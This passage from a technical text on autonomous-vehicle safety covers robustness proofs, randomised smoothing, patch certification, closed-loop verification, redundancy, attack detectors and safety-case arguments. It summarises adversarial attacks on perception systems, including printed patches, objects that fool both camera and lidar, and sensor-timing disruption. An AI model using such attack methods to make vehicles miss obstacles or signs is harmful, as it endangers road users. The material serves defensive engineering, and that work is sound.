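Any ordinary accuracy that a car loses through adversarial training affects every drive, but the training helps only where someone has put up a pattern. In the junction example from the previous section, natural errors caused 2 failures a day across the whole fleet while cross traffic was present, and the pattern caused 40. Suppose adversarial training made the pattern harmless but doubled the natural errors. It would add 2 failures every day and prevent 40 on each day that a pattern was in place, so the total would fall only if a pattern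 were in place on more than one day in 20. The accuracy figures for photographs do not predict the loss for a stop-sign detector, so a developer has to measure it.

### Proofs by bound propagation

A robustness proof uses one calculation to cover all permitted changes, rather than searching for a harmful one. For example, the linear detector from the earlier section takes 10,000 pixels as input, has weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and gives one image a score of 0.5. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.004, the score can move by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4. The score therefore stays between 0.1 and 0.9, and the detector still reports the sign for any change within that limit.

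*Bound propagation* repeats this calculation through the layers of a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain the main versions in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The simplest records only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, which is fast but ignores how the units depend on one another.

In one example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. Simple intervals give the sum a range of −4 to 4, but the sum is always 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. If safety requires the sum to be below 3, the interval method cannot prove that this requirement is met, even though it is. This overestimate of the range can grow rapidly from layer to layer.

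A more precise method, CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear formula in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in this example. Most networks also contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the graph of their output bends at zero. CROWN encloses this bend between straight lines. If a unit's input x can be anywhere between −1 and 3, its output never exceeds the upper line, 0.75 × (x + 1).

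These methods never confirm a false property, but they sometimes return "unknown" for a true one. A *complete* method resolves these unknowns by considering separately what happens when a unit's input is negative and when it is positive, since the output follows a straight line in each case. With 50 undecided units, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or more than 10¹⁵. Verification programs eliminate many cases early, but the worst-case effort still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. Graphics processor memory is another limit.

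Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual competition between these programs. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though a network's presence in the competition does not mean that any program proved its properties. Some tasks come close to driving, but in simplified form:

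- Traffic-sign classifiers with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to the values 1 and −1. The tasks cover three images per network, with up to eight minutes for each proof.
- A version of the YOLOv2 object detector with a much smaller core network and images of 52 × 52 pixels. The program has to prove that at least one detection of the object survives every permitted change.
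- Networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a CIFAR-100 network with 21 main layers, from a competition benchmark whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Proofs for individual images are therefore possible for networks of useful size, but they cover small images and very small changes.

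A proof also depends on the program that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes some tasks only to expose programs that confirm false properties. Many proof methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the processor in a car rounds its results. Rounding can change the network's answer if its score is extremely close to the decision boundary, so engineers who use such a proof need a margin large enough to cover the rounding error.

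### Randomised smoothing

Researchers can also limit a change by its total length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Bound propagation is less effective for this measure. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call tight and scalable proofs a significant open challenge. Their method improved the share of images with a proof by 17% to 57.5% on five networks for handwritten digits and small photographs.

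*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the image changes slightly, the old and new distributions of noisy copies still mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly. This method does not require analysing the network's layers.

With normally distributed noise, this argument gives a *certified radius*, a length within which no change can alter the answer:

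R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the leading class, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the network classifies a noisy copy as a stop sign with probability 0.99 and as a speed limit sign with probability 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. At that distance, the worst possible change would reduce the probability of the stop sign classification from 0.99 to 0.5.

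The system has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate is statistical. If the network classifies all 300 noisy copies of an image as "stop sign", the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. A camera taking 30 images a second would then require 9,000 classifications a second. The network must also recognise signs through heavy noise, which generally lowers its accuracy. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

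### Why a pixel radius does not cover a patch

A certified radius of 1.16 does not cover even one completely changed pixel. Turning a black pixel white changes each of its three colour values by 1, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing all 1,200 colour values in a 20 × 20 pixel patch by 0.5 gives a length of 0.5 × √1,200 ≈ 17.3, about 15 times the certified radius. To cover that patch with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the sign impossible to see.

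A radius is also poorly suited to changes in the scene. When the car moves forward or the sun comes out, most pixel values change, so the new image lies far outside the radius around the old one. A proof for 1,000 test images therefore covers 1,000 small regions, and the next image from the road will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Randomised smoothing can certify each new image as it arrives, but the certificate shows only that small changes to that image would not alter the answer. If an adversarial patch is already in view, the system may certify the wrong answer.

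*Patch certification* uses a threat model that fits the printed pattern better, in which the attacker can change the pixels in a limited area in any way but nothing else in the image. One approach covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each partly covered copy. If every possible position of the patch is fully covered in some copy, at least one copy is free of it. The system combines the detections so that an object found in that copy is not lost. The guarantee then holds for any pattern, including new ones.

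The proof depends on strict assumptions. The developer must specify the number and maximum size of the patches in advance. If 60 partly covered copies of the image are enough for one patch, two patches could require 60 × 60 = 3,600. The size limit must also hold as the camera approaches the sign, and a patch that covers 400 pixels from 30 m away covers about 1,600 from 15 m. If a pattern hides most of the sign, the detector can't find the sign in any copy.

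In tests with one patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured average precision of 68.50% and 69.16% for two certified defences, compared with 32.20% without a defence. The best uncertified defence reached 87.42%. However, they used an existing attack without adapting it to each defence, which favours the uncertified ones. The certified defences' scores also measure only performance under that attack, not the share of pedestrians for which the guarantee holds.

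### Closed-loop verification

A proof about a network's output does not establish what the vehicle will do. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu is an example. Its benchmark version consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, and the lowest of five outputs determines which turn the system advises. Ladner and colleagues include ten properties of these networks in 186 tasks, each limited to 116 seconds. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days or never finished.

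These properties concern single outputs. For example, one property might require that the network never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. Two aircraft could still collide after a series of advisories that are each permitted, perhaps because the advice keeps switching between left and right. To rule that out, engineers also have to model how the aircraft move.

*Closed-loop verification* calculates which states the *plant*, the physical system under control, can reach:

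1. Start with all positions and speeds that the vehicle could have now.
2. Determine every output that the network could give in those states.
3. Calculate where each output could take the vehicle a moment later.
4. Repeat for the whole period, and check that no reachable state is unsafe.

With five possible advisories at each step, there are 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) possible sequences over ten steps. Verification programs therefore merge similar states into larger sets. These sets may include states that the real vehicle cannot reach, so the program may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

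*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to systems that perceive their surroundings with a neural network. It first calculates the largest error that a permitted change to the image can cause in the network's estimate, then treats that error as a disturbance to the vehicle's motion.

An aircraft taxiing along a centre line illustrates the second step. Suppose a camera network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line with an error of at most 2 m, and the controller corrects half of the estimated distance at each control step. If the aircraft is at most D metres from the line, it will be at most 0.5 × D + 0.5 × 2 metres away after the next control step. For an aircraft that starts 1 m away, this bound rises to 1.5 m, 1.75 m and 1.875 m, but never exceeds 2 m. If the aircraft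 is safe up to 2.5 m from the line, it stays safe even if the network is wrong by up to 2 m in every image. With an error of up to 3 m, a steady bias could take it past 2.5 m.

This proof is more useful than one showing that the network's output is correct, but it is hard to apply to a real camera. Wang, Huang and colleagues demonstrated the first step on a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They tested the second step in a separate case study with a given error limit, so they did not verify a complete system with a camera.

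The 2026 competition indicates the size of the problems researchers now attempt. One task involves a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone, whose network has 275 parameters. The program has to prove that an energy-like quantity decreases as the drone moves, which keeps the drone from drifting out of a safe region. Other tasks involve safety certificates for control systems, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. By comparison, a car's object detector typically has millions of parameters and receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

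A larger task, with about 203,000 parameters, involves an aircraft taxiing system that steers by camera. An image generator placed in front of the controller produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values for variations in the surroundings. A proof can therefore cover a range of physical positions instead of a range of pixel values. The task requires only that the controller's output stay close to a simpler linear formula, which engineers could then use in a closed-loop analysis. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply when the taxiway has an adversarial pattern that the generator was not trained to produce.

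### Comparing a worst-case rate with a safety target

Because proofs are infeasible for most complete systems, some researchers have used attacks to estimate failure rates directly. A 2023 survey tested many combinations of attacks and defences on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It calculated failure rates by dividing the number of misclassified images by the processing time. Under attack, the rates were roughly 0.1 failures per second for the digits and 100 for the photographs. The survey used a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations, or about one failure in 32 years, and every configuration missed it by many orders of magnitude.

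The comparison does not validly estimate how often a vehicle would fail, because the failure rate it uses depends on the speed of the computer. A network that misclassifies half of all attacked images fails 50 times per second if it processes 100 of them per second, and 500 times if the processor is ten times as fast. The researchers acknowledge this effect. In a car, the camera determines how many images arrive, and time on the road is the relevant measure.

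The survey's failure rate assumes that every image is attacked, whereas a safety target covers all hours of operation, nearly all of them without an attack. The survey also counts each misread image as a failure, although a tracker may compensate for an isolated error. ISO 26262 applies its numerical failure rates to random hardware failures, which do not include a working network misreading an image. The survey excluded separate attack detectors because it assumed that every component must meet the target alone, but ISO 26262 allows sufficiently independent elements to share a requirement.

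The rate under attack, which the survey treats as the worst case, is not a true upper limit either. The survey used only 100 images and a small computing budget for each attack. A stronger attack could produce a higher rate, and heavy snow can change an image far more than the attacks were allowed to. The results are more useful for comparing defences on the same computer. They also support the survey's finding that no defence helped against every attack and that the defences reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

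A valid comparison needs two factors:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters with an attack per hour × chance that the vehicle fails dangerously in an encounter

Suppose attacks may cause at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and a car encounters an adversarial pattern once in 100,000 hours. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. A set of 3,000 independent closed-loop runs without a failure can support that limit, provided the runs represent the patterns that attackers will use. The encounter rate remains an assumption, because testing the car cannot confirm it. If cars encountered patterns ten times as often, the same runs would support a limit of one failure in 10 million hours, which is ten times the target rate.

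## Redundancy, monitoring and safe stops under attack

A car that may fail dangerously in at most one of 1,000 encounters with an adversarial pattern probably cannot rely on its sign detector alone. Engineers can design the rest of the car to stay safe when the detector is wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the edition of the Bureau of Indian Standards, calls an architecture that tolerates failures preferable to improving only the quality of the AI. The main measures catch different output insufficiencies:

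| Measure | What goes in | What decision comes out | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sensors | Camera, radar or lidar data on the same scene | A combined object list, or a warning that the sensors disagree | Missed or invented objects, wrong positions | Attacks that affect both sensors |
| Diverse models | One image, processed by several networks | A vote | Missed objects, wrong classes | Patterns that transfer between the networks |
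| Plausibility check | Successive object lists and the car's own motion | Accept, reject or flag an object | Unstable outputs, impossible positions or speeds | Errors that are steady from the first image |
| Input detector | Camera images | Normal or attacked | Any wrong output, if the altered image is recognisable | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Supervision function | The planned command, plus data from a map or a separate sensor | Pass, limit or replace the command | Dangerous commands, whatever caused them | Hazards that do not appear in its own data |

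### What a shared cause does to redundancy

Suppose two channels, such as a camera and a map, each miss a stop sign once in 1,000 demands, and the car fails to stop only if both miss it. The chance of a joint miss is:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A has missed

| How the failures are related | Chance that B misses when A has missed | Chance that both miss |
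|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% of failures share a cause | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| An attack that defeats A also defeats B half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

If 10% of failures share a cause, that cause accounts for almost all joint misses, and independent failures add less than one in a million to the probability of a joint miss. Making both channels ten times as reliable would cut joint misses a hundredfold if the channels were independent, but only tenfold if a tenth of the failures still shared a cause. Engineers therefore often gain more by separating the channels than by improving each one.

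The 1 in 2,000 figure is an average over all demands, calculated on the assumption that attacks cause all of A's misses. At a junction where a pattern is already in place, the camera might miss the sign on 90% of approaches. If the second channel also fails on half of those approaches, the car runs the sign on 45% of all approaches. If the pattern has no effect on the second channel, the rate is 0.9 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 1,100, just within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

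ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors so that redundant networks fail for different reasons. Using different networks alone gives uncertain protection, because some adversarial patterns that fool one network also fool others. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulating rain and glare would not reveal a shared weakness to an adversarial pattern, so the simulations should include attacks optimised against all the networks at once.

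The rule for combining the outputs also matters. A car that stops when either channel reports a sign will miss fewer signs, but it will also stop when either channel reports one falsely. If each channel does so once in 1,000 opportunities, the car makes about two unnecessary stops per 1,000, and an attacker who wants such a stop needs to fool only the weaker channel. Requiring both channels to agree reduces unnecessary stops, but the car then misses more signs, and an attacker who wants it to miss one needs to fool only the weaker channel.

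### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Combining sensors protects a car only if at least one of them still gives the right answer. A printed pattern often affects only the camera, because it changes a surface's colour but not its shape, which is what lidar measures. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this protection with objects whose altered shape affects both sensors.

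Adversarial objects designed with full knowledge of the fusion algorithms in Apollo and Autoware went undetected in more than 90% of cases on recorded driving scenes. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against others in about 75% of cases. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature scene, where both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. A conditional miss rate this high would still remove most of the benefit of the second sensor.

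Attackers can also defeat fusion in other ways:

- They can keep false data consistent across sensors. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 analysis, describes false lidar signals that agree with the camera's view. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), this attack compromised all eight perception algorithms in the test, including those that combined camera and lidar. The same survey describes a single object that affects camera, lidar and radar.
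- They can attack one sensor and let the fusion network spread the error. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) defeated camera-lidar networks through the camera alone, although lidar provides most of their information about distance.
- They can attack something that all the sensors share. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) disturbs the common timing, so that the car combines measurements from different moments. The measurements themselves are unaltered, so checks on their content find nothing wrong. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network.

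### Whether fusion helps

Recent tests show that adding a sensor does not necessarily provide a working back-up. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five camera-radar networks on recorded driving data and corrupted one sensor at a time. The strongest vertical motion blur in the camera image lowered the average precision of both object detectors by about 25%. Even the weakest vertical blur more than tripled the average error of one network that estimates distances.

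Corrupting the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the object detectors' precision by less than 3%. Such a small drop means that the radar contributed little, even if it looks like robustness. Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car ahead, the network may discard the radar echo that could have revealed it.

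The study did not compare the fused networks with camera-only ones, so it does not show that fusion makes detection worse. It also used general image and radar distortions rather than patterns optimised against each network, and no car acted on the results. Evidence on fusion is thin. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined fusion. They describe the fusion logic as a new dependency that an attacker can target, and found no defences that account for consistency between sensors.

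Fusion still makes many attacks harder, especially those that use a flat printed pattern. It works best when the second sensor can measure what the first one missed and can trigger braking independently. Radar can detect a vehicle that a patch hides from the camera, but it cannot recognize a stop sign, so a map is a more useful second channel for signs.

### Checks over time and against physics

A plausibility check compares each new output with earlier outputs and known physical limits. If the car detects an unobstructed stop sign at 30 m, it should detect it again at 25 m. If a pedestrian appears to move 5 m between images taken a twentieth of a second apart, the implied speed is 100 m/s, and the check can reject the new position.

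Some attacks cause obvious inconsistencies. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an altered stop sign severely disrupted detection over time at the distances that mattered for safety. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) studied vehicles that share sensor data and found that the similarity between successive object lists was normally about 0.8 but mostly below 0.3 under three standard attacks.

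However, a check over time cannot detect a pattern that hides the sign from the first image onwards, because the object lists are consistent if the sign is missing from all of them. Such a check can also miss small, steady errors. If it tolerates a deviation of 1 cm per image, an attacker can shift an object's apparent position by 1 m in five seconds at 20 images a second.

A disagreement between sensors also does not show which one is faulty. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar shows an obstacle, either could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and giving less weight to the sensor that departs further from the prediction. They did not test this, and the prediction will be wrong if the attack has corrupted the earlier scenes.

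### The AD2 study: attacks on two driving agents

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage camera attacks can do and how well a detector recognises them. They ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both agents combine camera and lidar data, and Interfuser also has a safety controller that constrains its steering, acceleration and braking.

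The agents drove a 1,130 m route in dense traffic, with 20 control steps a second. The attacks needed no access to the agents' parameters, and they altered only the camera images:

- *Blur* simulated the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser.
- *Ghost objects* were small changes to pixel values, designed to make object detectors report things that are not there.
- *Electromagnetic interference* added coloured strips to the image.

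The researchers altered the images at every step, every fourth step or every eleventh step. They measured a *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. For example, a collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
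| Blur at every step | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur at every fourth step | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur at every eleventh step | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Interference, nine settings | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

With constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Blurring fewer than two images a second still led to two collisions. The lidar worked normally throughout, so these runs are evidence that a second sensor inside the same network may not protect a car.

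A low driving score does not always mean dangerous driving. Under the strongest constant interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 because it got stuck after about 3 m, with no infractions. A safety engineer would assess that failure very differently from 11 collisions.

The weaker effects are uncertain because the results cover one route and the simulator's behaviour varies between runs. Strong interference at every fourth step left Transfuser with a perfect score, while weak interference at the same interval reduced its score to 13. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The large effect of constant blur on both agents is more convincing.

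### The AD2 detector: perfect accuracy on three known attacks

The detector takes two successive sets of images from the left, centre and right cameras. One part of its network compares the overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. It then classifies the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The detector classified all the test examples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics processor. A competing detector, CyberDet, classified 98.1% correctly and took 0.26 milliseconds.

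The perfect score still allows many false alarms. The test included 1,780 normal examples, so by the 3/n rule the false alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%. At 20 decisions a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. Ruling this out would require testing on far more normal driving, on many different roads.

The detector was trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, so the score does not show that it would recognise a new kind. General anomaly detection methods, which the researchers tried for comparison, did poorly. One recognised the blur but also flagged more than 99% of normal images as attacked.

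None of the three attacks used a printed pattern. Every camera that views a printed pattern records the same pattern, and it is still there in the next image, so it may not disturb the consistency across camera views and over time that the detector relies on.

Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for attacks that use those signals, but not for digital changes to pixels. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an input that fools both it and the driving network. Engineers should therefore test a detector against such attacks before relying on it, and also test whether an attacker can set it off on purpose.

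The researchers did not connect the detector to the car's controls. They suggest switching to a back-up controller after an alarm but leave this to future work, so the study does not show how many collisions the detector would have prevented.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through and delays the alarm. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives this relation for a detector that adds up evidence over successive measurements. To keep the chance of a late or missed alarm below δ, its guarantee needs at least this many measurements after the attack begins:

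(θ × h + ln(1/δ)) / c

Here h is the threshold, θ is a positive constant, and c describes how clearly the attacked data differ from normal data. A subtle attack has a small c, so detection takes longer.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms will probably be false. Suppose a car encounters an attack once in 100,000 hours, and its detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. The detector will raise 100 false alarms for every attack. If the car brakes hard each time, and one in 10,000 such stops causes a rear-end collision, the false alarms cause 0.01 collisions per attack. The detector then makes the car safer only if it prevents a collision in more than 1% of attacks. If it raised 120 false alarms an hour, it would raise 12 million for every attack, and braking hard each time would cause far more collisions than it could prevent.

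A useful evaluation therefore measures both the hazard that remains with the monitor in place and how long the monitor makes the function unavailable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compares monitors this way. Its results partly support an earlier finding that monitors that check a network's inputs may do no better than random ones.

### The time between detection and hazard

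An alarm is useful only if the car still has time to respond. Suppose a stop sign first becomes detectable at 35 m. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop under firm braking, which leaves 20 m, or 1.5 seconds, to detect that something is wrong and apply the brakes. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 26 m, which leaves only 0.6 seconds.

The AD2 detector runs in 0.16 milliseconds, which would use almost none of this time. Collecting evidence takes much longer. A monitor that waits for ten suspicious images at 20 images a second needs half a second, which is most of the time available under gentle braking.

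In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) calculate a *detection deadline*, the last moment before the system could reach an unsafe state. Their detector predicts each sensor reading from a model of the system's motion and averages the prediction errors over a window of time. When the deadline is close, the detector shortens the window, which gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

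In simulations of a turning vehicle with falsified readings, a detector with a fixed window missed the deadline in 34 of 100 runs, while the adaptive detector never missed it. However, the adaptive detector raised too many false alarms in 71 runs, compared with 5 for the fixed window. When the attacker delayed the readings instead, the adaptive detector still missed the deadline in 76 runs.

An alarm raised before a system reaches an unsafe state can still come too late for the system to recover. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues describe a small test car that was still on its track when a fixed-window detector raised the alarm, but hit an obstacle while trying to recover. Their detector continually calculates whether the system could still return to safety, and becomes more sensitive as the safety margin shrinks and less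 sensitive when the margin is large.

In simulated lane keeping with falsified readings, the fixed-window detector waited too long to guarantee recovery in 80 of 100 runs, and the new detector never did. The new detector also raised about half as many false alarms, but it raised more than the fixed-window detector in an aircraft simulation with the same kind of attack.

Both methods rely on simple linear models of motion and numerical readings such as speed or position. They would not detect a missing stop sign, because it does not contradict the car's motion. Engineers can still apply the principle to a camera by setting the alarm threshold according to how much road is left.

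### Supervision functions and what they depend on

A supervision function can prevent a dangerous command without recognising the attack. For a mapped stop line at distance D, it could limit the car's speed to:

v = √(2 × a × D)

With a braking deceleration a of 6 m/s², the limit is 13.4 m/s at 15 m and 7.7 m/s at 5 m. A car at 30 mph therefore drives normally until the last point where it can still stop, then brakes whether or not the camera has detected the sign. The function needs a map and the car's position and speed, but no output from the sign detector. It gives no protection at temporary signs missing from the map.

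A back-up that uses the object detector's output can fail when the detector does. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system whose emergency brake acts when the object detector reports a nearby obstacle. If a pattern hides a pedestrian from that detector, it affects both the planned path and the emergency brake. A separate radar or ultrasonic sensor could trigger the brake instead, but Cao and colleagues cite tests in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

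Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also propose estimating the detector's reliability from conditions such as fog, rain and light. A car could slow down when fog lowers the estimate, but a printed pattern on a clear day might not lower it.

Limits that are too strict make a car less useful. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that an AI component under very simple limits may end up merely imitating the limiter. Interfuser illustrates this trade-off. It generally lost less of its driving score under attack than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to Interfuser's safety controller. But without an attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the controller's effect.

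### When stopping is safe

Whether it is safe to stop depends on the place, the speed and the traffic behind the car. Near a mapped stop sign, a false alarm does little harm because the car should stop there anyway. A sudden stop on a motorway or halfway across a junction can be more dangerous than driving on, and it may be what the attacker wants, as the TIGARS analysis noted.

For a switch to a back-up, ISO/IEC TR 5469 requires both a correct alarm and a system that can reach the safe state from its current state, despite its inertia, without breaking a safety limit on the way. For a car, engineers could check at each moment whether it can still stop before the next conflict point and whether the traffic behind it can react.

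A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. After a weak alarm, the car can slow down and leave a larger gap. Halving its speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, from 15 m to less than 4 m in the stop-sign example, and gives the sensors more time. If other evidence confirms the problem, the car can pull over or stop. To pull over, it must find the edge of the road, so it needs a sensor that the attack has not affected.

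Aircraft have fewer safe states. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) bases certification on inherently safe design and on detecting errors during operation. Its example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. A taxiing aircraft can stop when the estimate becomes unreliable, but one about to land has to climb away and try again. The alarm must therefore come while the aircraft still has enough height, speed and fuel to do so.

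## Arguing in a safety case that adversarial inputs are dealt with

Even if a carmaker limits the car's speed near mapped stop signs and completes 3,000 closed-loop runs without a failure, it still has to convince an assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the safety case, the carmaker explains how each piece of evidence bears on that conclusion and states its assumptions.

Engineers usually draw the argument in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a diagram that leads from one broad claim at the top to evidence at the bottom. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use these elements:

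- A *goal* is a claim, such as "the car stops at every mapped stop sign".
- A *strategy* explains how engineers have divided a claim into smaller ones.
- A *solution* is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- *Context* states what a claim applies to, such as one car model on urban roads.
- An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

A claim can also be an *away goal*, which engineers refer to in one module but argue in another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. In this scheme, the argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, so test reports without such rules are not yet a safety case.

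### A branch for the stop sign

The top claim in the carmaker's safety case needs to be a rate, for example that the vehicle runs a stop sign because of an adversarial patch at most once in 100 million hours of driving. If the carmaker claimed that this never happens, one counterexample would refute the claim and no number of tests could establish it. The context for the claim is one Level 4 car model with one software version, and a threat model in which the attacker knows the network completely and can put up a printed pattern of limited size, but cannot reach the car's electronics.

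The strategy is to multiply how often a car encounters a patch by how often it fails in an encounter:

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Patches make the car run a stop sign at most once in 100 million hours | G3 multiplied by G4 | As strong as the weaker of the two |
| G2. The threat model includes the patches that attackers are likely to use | Joint HARA and TARA, review of published attacks | Evidence for known attacks, assumption for new ones |
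| G3. A car encounters such a patch at most once in 100,000 hours | Expert judgement | Assumption |
| G4. The car runs the sign in at most one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 independent closed-loop runs without a failure, using the strongest attack found | Direct evidence, if the runs represent real roads and patches |
| G5. The supervision function slows the car before every mapped stop line, even if the camera finds no sign | Runs in which engineers delete all sign detections, checks of the map | Direct evidence |
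| G6. The carmaker finds a working patch and protects its cars within a day | Drills on a test track | Direct evidence for the procedure, assumption for real attacks |

G4 needs the supervision function in G5. In the closed-loop tests described earlier, a simulated car that relied on its camera crossed the line in all ten runs at 35 mph under the redesigned attack on YOLOv5.

The supervision function in turn depends on the map. Suppose 5% of encounters are with temporary signs that the map does not show, and the car fails in 10% of these. Even if it never fails elsewhere, it fails in 0.5% of all encounters, which is five times the limit in G4. The 3,000 runs would reveal this only if they included temporary signs.

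G3 is the most fragile claim. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, it allows ten encounters a day across the fleet, or 3,650 a year. In the junction example from the section on rating risk, 2,000 cars passed the pattern every day, so a single pattern would use up the year's allowance in less than two days. This is why G6 sets a limit of one day. Even with that limit, two such attacks a year would exceed the allowance. Testing G4 more thoroughly does not reduce the effect of an error in G3.

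### How published methods and cases treat attacks

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a partly completed argument that engineers fill in for their own system.

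AMLAS covers attacks both in its safety requirements and during deployment. A security requirement counts as a safety requirement if it affects how safety-critical the network's output is, as a requirement to resist a patch that hides a stop sign clearly does. During deployment, engineers must record erroneous inputs, including those from adversarial behaviour, in an erroneous behaviour log. They must design the system to stay acceptably safe despite the wrong outputs they predict. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each safety requirement, but engineers choose which tests or proofs to use.

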